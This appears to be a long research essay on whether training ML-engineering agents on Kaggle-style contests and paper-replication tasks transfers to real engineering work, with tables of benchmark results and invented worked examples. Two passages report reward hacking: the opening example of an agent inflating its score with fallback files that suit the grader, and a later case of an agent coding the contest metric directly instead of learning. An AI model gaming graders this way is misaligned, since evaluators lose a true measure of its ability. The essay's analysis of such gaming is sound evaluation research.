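The score rises by 28 points (12 from debugging and 16 from suiting the grader), but ability at the job rises by only 8. If fallbacks do harm in real work, their inference weight is negative and the gain at the job is less than 8. For the narrower claim that the agent can find faults in machine learning code, debugging has an inference weight of 1 and the gain is 20 points, which is still less than the rise in the score.

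Nobody knows these weights for a real benchmark, and it isn't always obvious which habits belong in which row. Producing a valid file, for example, matters at work too. Shepard faced the same difficulty with essay tests and suggested that teachers discuss it case by case. It is defensible to have pupils practise writing to a prompt if they also do plenty of other writing, but not to tell them to add paragraph breaks anywhere because scorers read too fast to notice.

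A more accurate grader would help, but only with the flaws it can detect. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that software project maintainers would reject many of the bug fixes that pass SWE-bench's automated tests. A more direct check for the debugging agent is to keep the same faults but change what the grader rewards, for example by giving no credit for a fallback file. An agent that has learned to debug should still find the slipped labels, while one that relied on the fallback should lose most of its gain.

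## Is most machine learning engineering already like a Kaggle competition?

In the invented example of the debugging agent, deciding what to measure made up 60% of an engineer's job and none of the contest. If it made up only 5% of the job in reality, practicing on contests would be much closer to practicing for the job.

### The argument from resemblance

The argument that contests are good training for engineers has two premises and a conclusion:

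1. Much machine learning engineering consists of improving a measurable number on given data with limited computing power.
2. A Kaggle competition consists of the same thing.
3. Training on competitions is therefore training on the job.

Chan and colleagues, who built MLE-bench, hold a view close to this. They write that their 75 competitions reflect "day-to-day skills that ML engineers use in frontier labs", such as preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and debugging weak models. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each competition. The team also believed that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably do many open-ended machine learning tasks. They know the work well, but they relied on their own judgement and did not record how engineers spend their time.

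The prize money is some further evidence. The 75 competitions offered about $1.9 million in prizes for problems such as predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade and reading ancient scrolls, so organisations presumably wanted those problems solved.

Researchers at AI companies sometimes turn their own work into a contest too. Developments Today's *A contest built to test more than models* describes Parameter Golf, an eight-week OpenAI challenge with more than 1,000 participants. They trained small language models on a fixed set of web text and tried to minimise the error on text held back from training. The model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. Like the nanoGPT speedrun, this is language-model research with given data, a single score and a compute limit, so the first premise applies beyond business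 data in tables.

Someone can defend contests without claiming that they cover the whole job. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and most predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate their field. They also asked for harder, more open-ended tasks and closer measurement of reliability, which suggests they thought the existing tests were useful but incomplete.

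### What competitions leave out

Chan and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Their competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean and well-documented data, and a clear metric. Real AI research may have no clear problem statement, and "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". In the molecular contest described earlier, other people had defined the problem and chosen the dataset and metric before the agent started.

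Competitions also test little of the work of running large training jobs. MLE-bench gives an agent one GPU, while the developers of leading models spread a training run over thousands. GPT-4o earned medals at about the same rate even without the hardware that much of the profession spends its time managing. Chan and colleagues measured a medal rate of 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and they found no sign in the logs they read that the agent had tried to use the second GPU. A newer model might make better use of it.

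Engineers at work mostly change a large body of existing code, whereas a contest entry is usually a new program that nobody else has to maintain. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests this kind of work with ten tasks from private codebases that companies use in production. The best of eight combinations of model and scaffold, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, solved 38.8%. This is only a rough indication of how agents would do in a machine learning codebase, because there are only ten tasks and they involve things like billing and taxes.

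The contest ends when the agent submits its predictions, but a company still has to deploy the model and keep it working. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes scaling and deploying systems in its definition of AI development work, alongside designing, training and fine-tuning them.

A Kaggle contestant can use a hidden test to check whether an improvement is real, but an engineer has to design that check, and may find that the apparent gain came from a leak in the data or a lucky run. Engineers may spend more of their effort on such checks as agents take over the programming. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which agents updated old scientific programs. In those cases, much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results.

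Agents are improving at some of these judgements. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of the next step in a research project matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is an imperfect measure, since the human may have chosen badly. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which leading agents performed poorly on open-ended research. It doesn't settle whether this weakness would delay the automation of AI research.

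None of this refutes the first premise, which concerns "much" of the work. An engineer could choose a metric in an afternoon and then spend three months improving the score. To settle this, someone would have to list engineers' tasks and measure how long each one takes.

### Inventories of the work

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Its entries are too broad for this purpose. One task of a computer research scientist, for instance, is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI did not compare these with competitions, but set beside MLE-bench they line up roughly as follows:

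| Category | Work it covers | What a Kaggle-style task includes |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | How the agent spends its own time |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Ideas for solving a problem that someone else has set |
| Build | Code and datasets | New code, with most of the data supplied |
| Run | Training and testing runs, hardware, serving | Short training runs on one machine |
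| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | The agent's own experiments |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Almost nothing |

A contest therefore involves part of nearly every category, but doesn't cover any of them fully. For example, Epoch AI divides "Run" into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping a live service reliable. An agent in a contest has to monitor its own training script, but it has no cluster or live service to maintain.

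Epoch AI assembled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming. It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement), but calls these ratings quite subjective. The list helps show what a benchmark omits, but it doesn't include the hours spent on each task, so it can't establish whether contest-like work makes up most of the job.

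OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) applied Epoch AI's categories to the company's own coding agents, counting the tokens they produced for each kind of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. The agents' focus on well-defined work gives the first premise only limited support, because the count covers only what researchers handed over. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Token counts are also a poor guide to importance, since a decision to abandon a project may take only one sentence.

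Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the index behind this estimate weights each task by the human time it takes and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under supervision, which is almost exactly level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The index could help test whether this work resembles a Kaggle competition if Anthropic also recorded which tasks began with fixed data and a fixed metric.

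These inventories make it plausible that a substantial part of the work resembles a competition, but they give little support for "most", at least if a competition must have all of its usual features. Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or drawing conclusions from whatever is easiest to measure. This problem affects even close outside study of a leading developer, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and cautions that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

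### Why agents monitor training well and write serving code badly

In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) with estimated success rates for different kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October agents working without human help completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

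Both kinds of work are part of machine learning engineering, but agents succeeded about three times as often at one as at the other. A single medal rate could not predict both success rates. A company that needs serving code should therefore test agents on writing it, even if they do well in contests.

A measurable goal like a contest's is evidently not enough to make a task easy for agents. Serving code often has a clear number to improve, such as how many requests a machine can answer per second, but agents did much worse at it than at monitoring, which has no submission to rank and consists largely of noticing that something has gone wrong.

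The gap also doesn't show whether practice on competition-like tasks helped with either kind of work, because the figures don't compare models with and without such practice. The gap could have other explanations, such as serving tasks being harder or longer. The standard of success may differ too. If most training runs are healthy, an agent can often be right by reporting that nothing is wrong, whereas serving code has to work.

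Researchers also choose what to delegate, which makes success rates hard to compare over time. OpenAI estimates that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. For example, suppose an agent's success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring makes up a tenth of its tasks, it succeeds 30% of the time overall. If researchers then learn to give it monitoring for four tenths of its tasks, its overall rate rises to 47% without any improvement in the agent.

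A contest is stricter than the job in one respect, because an agent in MLE-bench works alone, while OpenAI's researchers can correct an agent that goes wrong. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Training on contests might teach an agent to persist without help, but it gives the agent no practice in asking a colleague what the task is for.

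### One engineer's week

The numbers below are invented for a hypothetical engineer at a parcel company whose model predicts which deliveries will be late. The importance column divides 100 points among the engineer's tasks according to how much the company would lose if the engineer did each one badly.

| Task | Fixed dataset | Fixed metric | Hidden test | Hours | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
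| Tune the current model on last year's deliveries | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 10 |
| Try a new type of model on the same data | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 10 |
| Watch a long training run and restart it after a crash | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 5 |
| Make the live service answer faster | No | Yes | No | 7 | 10 |
| Find out why one depot's arrival times are missing | No | No | No | 7 | 25 |
| Agree with depot managers what counts as "late" | No | No | No | 2 | 25 |
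| Work out whether last month's gain was real or due to a quiet season | No | No | No | 3 | 10 |
| Review a colleague's code and report progress | No | No | No | 2 | 5 |

The share of the week that resembles a competition depends on both the definition and the weighting:

| Weighting | Fixed dataset, metric and hidden test | Fixed metric only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 25% | 50% |
| Hours | 40% | 65% |
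| Importance | 20% | 35% |

The engineer spends most of the week improving a number, but four fifths of what matters lies outside anything like a Kaggle contest. A defender and a critic of the resemblance argument could therefore both truthfully cite the same week as evidence.

Even the importance weights are too simple, because they treat the tasks as separate. If the managers choose a bad definition of "late", the engineer will spend 16 hours tuning models to predict the wrong thing. OpenAI similarly says that a failure at any step of its own research can hold up the whole process.

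Hours are the natural weighting for someone who wants to know how much time an agent would save. Suppose contest training makes an agent so good that the contest-like work takes a tenth as long. If that work makes up a share *s* of the week and becomes *k* times faster, the week as a whole speeds up by

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k} = \frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/10} \approx 1.56$$

The 40-hour week shrinks to 25.6 hours. Even if the contest-like work took no time, the speedup would be only 1.67x. The remaining work is also much less like a competition, since only 1.6 of the 25.6 hours, or 6%, now fit the strict definition. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate would take up more of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks.

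The company could respond by turning more of its work into contests. Once the managers have defined "late" and someone has repaired the depot's records, an agent can test hundreds of models on a hidden set of deliveries. Skill learned on Kaggle-style tasks then becomes more valuable, if it carries over to data the agent has never seen. But for each new contest, someone still has to choose the target, obtain the data and check that a better score leads to fewer surprised customers.

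## Does Kaggle-style training transfer to fresh problems?

Companies will mostly give machine learning agents problems that nobody has posted on Kaggle. Researchers have studied whether Kaggle-style practice helps with such problems by training models on some tasks and testing them on others. They have mostly used open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

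A problem can be new in several ways. The examples in the table are for an agent trained on a contest to predict house prices in one city.

| What is new | Example | Do the experiments below test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | House prices in another city | Yes, nearly all of them |
| Domain | Magnetic interactions between atoms | Yes, but not separately from new data |
| Scaffold | A similar contest, attempted through a different coding tool | Yes, two of them |
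| Benchmark | Contests that another team collected and scores differently | Yes, several of them |
| Kind of work | Improving a program that helps a language model solve mathematics problems | Only for work with an automatic score |

### How SandMLE turns 60 competitions into 848 tasks

Zhou and colleagues call the method in their Meta experiment SandMLE. Four language-model agents build each task in turn. In one case they started from a contest about identifying animal species in photographs and ended with a task about damaged roads:

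1. The Data Strategist reduces the contest to its structure, here 23 classes of image, a few of them very common and most of them rare. It picks a new subject and an extra difficulty, in this case road photographs with motion blur from a moving car. It also invents a hidden rule that connects each image to its correct label.
2. The ML Developer writes a program that draws the images, with cracks and potholes on a textured surface, and labels them by the rule. Here the rule sets the severity of the damage from contrast and the share of pixels that lie on an edge. The program also trains some simple models on the data, and their scores determine the medal thresholds.
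3. The MLOps Engineer writes the grader. For the road task it chose a measure that gives every type of damage equal weight, because otherwise an agent could do well by labelling every road "intact". A score of 0.68 earns gold and 0.55 silver.
4. The Technical Writer describes the task and lists the files, leaving out the answers.

The finished road task has 147 images. When a program crashes, the agent that wrote it sees the error and tries again. Zhou and colleagues began with 1,200 task ideas. They lost 81 while generating the data, 13 while building the graders and 194 in a final check. That check requires the medal thresholds to be in the right order and the highest one to beat a file of random predictions. They used 848 of the remaining 912 tasks for training and 64 for validation.

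Besides the stepped reward described earlier, Zhou and colleagues tried one that gave only 0.1 for format and 0.9 for a gold medal. With that reward, their models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters won three, four and three medals on the 22 Lite competitions, the same as without training. Small models rarely reach gold by luck, so most attempts in a group earn almost the same reward and GRPO has little to learn from.

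The Lite competitions differ from the training tasks in more than subject. They use real data, and a piece of code can run for up to four hours, compared with 90 seconds in training. An agent can't succeed at them just by repeating what worked on 150 artificial images. But the prediction file and the medal thresholds work the same way, and the main scaffold is also the same. It is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning, running code and reading the output.

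### Results on the 22 Lite competitions

Other teams trained on real competitions. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 202 competitions from MLE-Dojo and removed the 68 that also appear in MLE-bench. They trained the model on single steps because running each competition in full would have taken too long. Every draft the model wrote, including those that crashed, became a possible starting point for later training. The software more often chose starting points from which the model sometimes did well and sometimes badly.

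*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 288 Kaggle tasks, also with none from MLE-bench. It rewards the model after each experiment instead of at the end of the contest. All three teams tested on the Lite split, and the table converts their medal rates into numbers of competitions out of 22. Some of these numbers have decimals because Cai and Du report averages.

| Experiment | Model | Medals before training | Medals after training |
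|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 8B | 3 | 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14B | 4 | 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30B | 3 | 6 |
| Cai and colleagues | 30B | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| Du and colleagues | 35B | 8.3 | 16.0 |

Each SandMLE gain is too small to mean much on its own. Suppose the 8B model won the same three medals after training as before, plus two more. If training had no effect, and each changed result was equally likely to be an improvement or a loss, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time. Five improvements and no losses would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

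Results also vary between identical runs. When Cai and colleagues tested their untrained 30B model three times, its medal rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, or 1.4 competitions. An increase of one or two medals in a single run could easily be noise. The 14B model's medal count before training is doubtful as well. Zhou and colleagues report four medals in total, but their bronze, silver and gold counts add up to six. If six is right, the model did slightly worse after training.

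Cai and colleagues have a much stronger result. Their model's medal rate rose 24 points, from 27.3% to 51.5%, with a standard deviation between runs of 6.4 points before training and 8.6 after. Some of the improvement came from reliability, as the share of valid submissions rose from 85% to 100% and the average number of steps the agent needed to produce its first valid file fell from 18.5 to 3.7. But the share of competitions in which it beat the median human entrant rose 29 points, about twice the increase in valid submissions, so its solutions must also have improved.

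Repeated runs help establish how well the model does on these 22 contests, but it might do better or worse on another 22.

*MLExpert* reports the largest gain, and reinforcement learning accounts for less than a third of it. Du and colleagues first trained the model to imitate general coding and tool-use sessions, which raised the average from 8.3 medals to 10.3. They then trained it to imitate stronger models working on Kaggle and scientific tasks, which raised the average to 13.7. Reinforcement learning added the last 2.3 medals.

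The choice of reinforcement learning method also made a large difference. Ordinary GRPO lowered the average from 13.7 medals to 12.3 in *MLExpert* and raised it only from 6.0 to 7.7 in *AceGRPO*. A team that tried only ordinary GRPO might have concluded that training on competitions helps very little.

### Learning from nine or ten tasks

Smaller experiments give some idea of how varied an agent's training tasks need to be. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on nine machine learning tasks and tested it on ten others from MLE-bench. They first trained it to imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by a GPT-4o-mini agent, then used reinforcement learning on single steps. In each test, the model had to improve a working script, and its score was the percentage improvement averaged over eight attempts.

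Across the ten new tasks, the trained agent improved the scripts by an average of 15.9%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary version of the same model. But two contests, one on denoising and one about whales, accounted for 79% of the total gain. The median improvement was only 1.8%, and the improvement on a contest about online comments was 0.01%. The average also mixes different scales, since an error rate can fall by half but an accuracy that starts at 95% has little room to rise.

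Transfer depended heavily on whether the model first went through the imitation stage. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning to the standard model, the resulting model improved scripts by about 13% on training tasks but made them about 12% worse on new ones. With the imitation stage, scripts improved by 18% on training tasks and 16% on new ones. Transfer also improved with more training tasks. The average gain on new tasks was close to zero after imitation alone, and rose to about 3%, 6% and 16% when reinforcement learning used three, six and nine tasks. This fits the argument that varied practice transfers better, although the last three tasks may have been more useful than the others.

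*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only to advise a second model, which does the programming and can request help when it is stuck. The adviser, an 8B model, learned from 1,000 such requests in ten Kaggle tasks. It earned +1 if its suggestion improved the score, 0 if it did not and −1 if the suggestion was in the wrong format.

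Zhang and colleagues tested the adviser on 51 other MLE-bench competitions, using a scale on which 0 is the worst human score and 100 the best. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the programmer, the average score rose 9.8%, from 53.2 with the untrained adviser to 58.4 with the trained one. The paper's abstract reports an 11.5% improvement, which is based on the best of three runs (56.6 to 63.1). An untrained Claude Sonnet 3.5 did just as well as the trained adviser, averaging 58.5 in the same role.

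A different model prepared the submission file, so the adviser can't have raised the score by learning to fill it in correctly. The adviser seems to have learned which kinds of suggestion work. Ideas for new features (quantities calculated from the raw data) rose from 13% to 21% of its suggestions, and in Zhang and colleagues' records such ideas improved the score more often than any other kind. The advice also helped when a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the code, raising the average from 25.2 to 29.8.

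Some of the 51 test competitions closely resemble the training tasks. For example, the adviser trained on a contest about toxic online comments run by the company Jigsaw, and the test includes an earlier Jigsaw contest on the same subject. Excluding identical competitions doesn't remove these near-matches, though an overlap audit, covered below, could reveal them.

### Changing the scaffold

If a model has become a better engineer, it should also do better with tools it did not train with. Zhou and colleagues tested this with AIDE, the scaffold designed for Kaggle contests, and with AIRA, which also searches for better solutions by repeatedly revising code. These are the results on the 22 Lite competitions:

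| Model | Scaffold | Medals before | Medals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| 14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| 30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| 30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

Training raised the 30B model's medal count under ReAct from three to six, but under AIDE its medal rate stayed at 13.6%, with one fewer gold and one more bronze. That tie contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that the trained models beat the untrained ones in every combination.

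The direction of the results is still fairly consistent. Adding the three ReAct results gives 25 medals before training and 37 after, out of 154 attempts. This is better evidence than any single row, but much weaker than results from 154 separate competitions, because the same 22 competitions appear seven times and the trained models come from only three training runs.

AIDE may help an untrained model with the same things that training teaches, such as persisting after a crash. The untrained 14B model produced a valid file in all 22 competitions under AIDE and in 16 under ReAct. Another possible reason is that ReAct agents are instructed to grade their submissions with a scoring tool and keep refining them. An agent could get better at using that tool without getting better at checking its own work, and this skill would help less in a scaffold that lacks the tool.

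Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo. The score, HumanRank, is roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agent beats. The last column is the total score divided by the number of valid submissions, assuming invalid ones score zero.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions, of 62 | HumanRank | Average per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MLE-Agent | 17 → 25 | 9.62 → 12.55 | 35 → 31 |
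| 14B, AIDE | 46 → 47 | 37.73 → 37.86 | 51 → 50 |
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 44 → 52 | 29.12 → 38.56 | 41 → 46 |
| 30B, AIDE | 37 → 48 | 25.99 → 28.72 | 44 → 37 |

HumanRank rose in every row, but the gain for the 14B model under AIDE was negligible. The 32% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the 30B model under MLE-Agent, MLE-Dojo's own scaffold. That is also the only row in which the average valid submission improved. Additional valid submissions account for a little over half of that row's 9.4-point gain, and better predictions account for the rest.

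In the other rows, the trained models finished more contests but did no better in the ones they finished. Their averages may slightly understate their skill, since they include contests that the untrained model couldn't finish, which were probably harder. Finishing more contests shows real skill if the improvement comes from getting programs to run, but less so if it comes from using the right column names. Giving both models some practice with the format before testing them, a method called train-before-test, would help distinguish these cases.

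Imitation transferred much worse. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of the 30B model to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 original competitions. Under ReAct, it won five medals, two more than the untrained model. Under MLE-Agent, it submitted only 11 valid files in 62 competitions, compared with 44 for the untrained model. It had evidently learned habits that helped under ReAct but interfered with its work under MLE-Agent.

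*MLExpert* found better transfer. Du and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning in a scaffold they built, then also tested it in Claude Code, a general coding tool. There its medal rate was 69.7%, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model. The gain was 27 points in Claude Code and 35 in their own scaffold, so most of what the model had learned on competitions did not depend on that scaffold.

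### A model trained on its own test

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) does not test transfer, although its title suggests that it belongs with the experiments above. Yang and colleagues trained a 3B model separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks, for one to three days per task. The reward for a valid submission was its score from the benchmark's grader. After training on a task, they sampled 128 solutions to that same task and reported the best.

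By the best-of-128 measure, the small model after training beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE on 9 of the 12 tasks, including one where Claude had produced no valid submission. The comparison favors the small model because its training used scores from the hidden test set, which MLE-bench does not give to agents. The experiment shows that a weak model can find a good solution to one problem if it can try thousands of times and see the result. This could be useful to a company with one valuable problem and a reliable way to score answers. It doesn't show that the model would do any better on a task it wasn't trained on, and Yang and colleagues leave that question to future research.

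In one contest in the same paper, the agent had to pick out the words that convey the feeling in a tweet. During an early training run, it settled on a program that coded the contest's similarity measure directly and used it to search each test tweet for the best phrase, without training a model. This raised the agent's reward but taught it to avoid machine learning.

### Work other than competitions

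Du and colleagues also tested *MLExpert* on tasks unlike Kaggle contests. In one test, the agent had to improve a Python program that helps a small fixed model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The agent could tune the program on the 2025 problems, and they tested the result on problems from other years. The original program got 20.0% of those right. The untrained agent raised this to 23.3%, slightly worse than asking the small model five times and taking the most common answer. *MLExpert* raised it to 43.7%.

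In another test, the agent had to improve one component of an existing research program, such as an algorithm for working out cause and effect from data. Du and colleagues chose 12 of these tasks in 12 fields. The trained model did better than the untrained one on ten, tied on one and did worse on one, and the average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425. These tasks are closer to an engineer's usual job of changing existing code than a contest is.

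Du and colleagues also used NatureBench Lite, in which an agent tries to match or beat results from ten scientific papers. The number of clear improvements on the published result rose from none to five. This is weaker evidence that Kaggle practice transfers, because the model had also practised for a very similar test, on training tasks built from 164 other papers by following NatureBench's approach.

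*MLExpert* tied with two much larger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, on the Lite split in Du and colleagues' scaffold. If practice had merely inflated its score, it should have fallen far behind them on other tasks. On the mathematics task, it scored between their 48.1% and 40.0%. On NatureBench Lite, it matched seven of the ten published results, while they each matched nine. It mostly kept up with them, so a large part of the gain looks like real skill at improving a measured result.

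But the experiment can't isolate the effect of Kaggle tasks, because the model also learned from general coding sessions and scientific work. Every test supplied a goal and an automatic score, and none required the agent to choose what to measure or find out why some data were missing. Those two tasks accounted for half the total importance of the work in the invented engineer's week.

Research outside machine learning engineering gives reason for caution about transfer to unfamiliar work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained 3B and 7B models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search-based quiz, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

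| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7B | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

Less than a tenth of the improvement carried over. Results also depended heavily on which environments were paired. Training on the quiz raised the 7B model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both require good search queries. Training in the grid world lowered it to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to rely on the list.

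Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A new Kaggle contest is more like a harder shopping task than a new environment, because the files, the tools and the form of the answer stay the same. An agent could therefore improve a lot on MLE-bench Lite but improve little, or even get worse, at work it has to do in a different way.

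### Closed competitions and fresh ones

All the Kaggle contests in these experiments had closed before the researchers used them, so even contests left out of reinforcement learning may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, possibly with winning solutions. Kaggle-style practice could then partly train the model to make better use of memorized material. Comparing a model before and after practice doesn't rule this out, because both versions were pretrained on the same text. Chan and colleagues found that disguising the contest descriptions made little difference to GPT-4o's performance, but they did not compare a model before and after Kaggle-style practice.

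Offline copies can also be easier than the original contest. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a Kaggle contest about whether Reddit comments break a given rule, in which some test rules never appear in the training data. If someone rebuilt this contest offline by splitting off a random part of the training data as a test set, every rule in the new test set would probably also appear in training, which would remove the hardest part of the problem. A careful builder would avoid this by holding back whole rules, but the live contest already includes the unseen rules.

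A cleaner experiment would use contests that opened after the model's pretraining text was collected. Researchers would enter two versions of the model, one saved before Kaggle-style training and one after, with the same scaffold and computing budget. Both would have to enter before other contestants published their solutions. Since MLE-bench gives no public leaderboard feedback, researchers would also have to limit that feedback equally for both versions.

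The number of contests they would need depends on the size of the effect. Let *u* be the share of contests in which only the trained model wins a medal, and *v* the share in which only the untrained one does. The gain in medal rate is *u* − *v*, and with *n* contests its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to the choice of contests, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u - v)^2}{n}}$$

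Suppose *u* is 20% and *v* is 10%, for a gain of 10 points. With 22 contests, the standard error is 11.5 points, which is larger than the gain. With seven contests, the number of tasks in MLRC-Bench, a benchmark of research competitions, it is 20 points. Researchers would need about 116 contests to make the gain twice its standard error, and that many suitable contests might take a long time to open.

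Larger gains take far fewer contests to confirm. If *u* is 30% and *v* is 5%, the gain is 25 points, about what Cai and colleagues found, and 19 contests are enough by the same standard. The gains in *AceGRPO* and *MLExpert* should be visible in about 20 fresh contests if they carry over in full. A gain as small as the 8B model's two extra medals would be very hard to confirm.

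## Does practice at replicating papers teach research skill?

Replicating a research paper leaves more decisions to an agent than a Kaggle contest does. A paper presents a claim and some evidence, but usually omits many of the decisions its authors made. The agent has to make these itself, so replication might teach judgement that contests don't. The most direct test of this idea comes from Inherent, an AI laboratory. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built a set of replication tasks called Replica and used it to train an agent called Faraday.

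### How a figure becomes a task

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026. The 68 test tasks come from "AI-for-science" papers, which apply machine learning to subjects such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro makes the tasks in three steps:

1. It finds every plot of results in the paper's main text, along with the caption.
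2. It draws a box around the plot, and a checking step corrects boxes that are in the wrong place.
3. The software permanently removes the plot from the PDF.

The team then inspected every task by hand and dropped the faulty ones.

The agent receives the paper with the figure removed, the figure's caption, and 60 minutes on a seventh of one H200 GPU. It has to run real experiments, draw the missing figure and write up what it did. It can use the internet, but not to fetch the original paper or any code based on it. Many of the original experiments would take far longer than an hour, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

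### Grading work that has no exact answer

A program can't easily check whether a small experiment is a fair version of a large one. Falck and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task, without showing it the original figure. One task comes from a 2002 paper on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The figure compares two designs, one of which has extra "peephole" connections that are meant to help it measure time. The rubric has five parts:

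| Part | What earns a high score on this task |
|---|---|
| Visual match | A labelled curve for each design, showing how much training it needs as the time intervals get longer |
| Scientific claim | The peephole design needs much less training at several intervals, or the agent clearly reports that it doesn't |
| Implementation | Both designs, built as the paper describes and trained on the same timing task |
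| Use of the budget | Several intervals tested, with bugs fixed and experiments rerun |
| Integrity | Real results, obtained within the rules |

The judge, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, has ten minutes to examine the agent's code, the full record of its work and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores each part from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average score. Because scores vary between readings, the team averaged three readings per attempt in the later stages of training.

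Ordinary GRPO gives every piece of text in an attempt the same advantage. That is a crude signal for an hour of work, which in Faraday's case averaged about 50 turns (rounds of thinking and acting). The judge therefore also decides how much credit each turn deserves. If turn *k* contains *n*ₖ tokens, the software scales the judge's weights *u*ₖ so that

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

and multiplies the advantage in each turn by its weight. Suppose an attempt has turns of 100, 300 and 100 tokens, and the judge gives the opening turn three times the weight of each of the others. The scaled weights are 2.14, 0.71 and 0.71. The opening turn now has three times as much influence per token, but the total over the 500 tokens is unchanged. When the team removed this step late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 updates.

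### Results on new subjects

This training turned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, into Faraday. Faraday plans the research and delegates the programming to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. Comparing Faraday with GPT-5.5 working alone tests whether supervision by a small trained model can improve the work of a model that is stronger at programming.

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the AI-for-science tasks. On the AI-for-science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The machine learning tasks, which Falck and colleagues call "in-distribution", are the same 242 tasks that Faraday trained on. With ten tasks per update and 659 updates, it would have practised each one about 27 times, making eight attempts each time. Of the two win rates, only the 60% is therefore evidence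 of transfer, and it is well above the 33% expected if the three agents were equally good.

Access to GPT-5.5 as a tool doesn't explain the gain by itself. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B with the same tool was the weakest agent tested and did worse than GPT-5.5 alone. Better instructions didn't close the gap either. Claude Opus 4.8 revised GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds using the judge's feedback, and the score barely changed.

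How far the skill transfers is harder to say, because the training and test tasks differ in little besides their subject:

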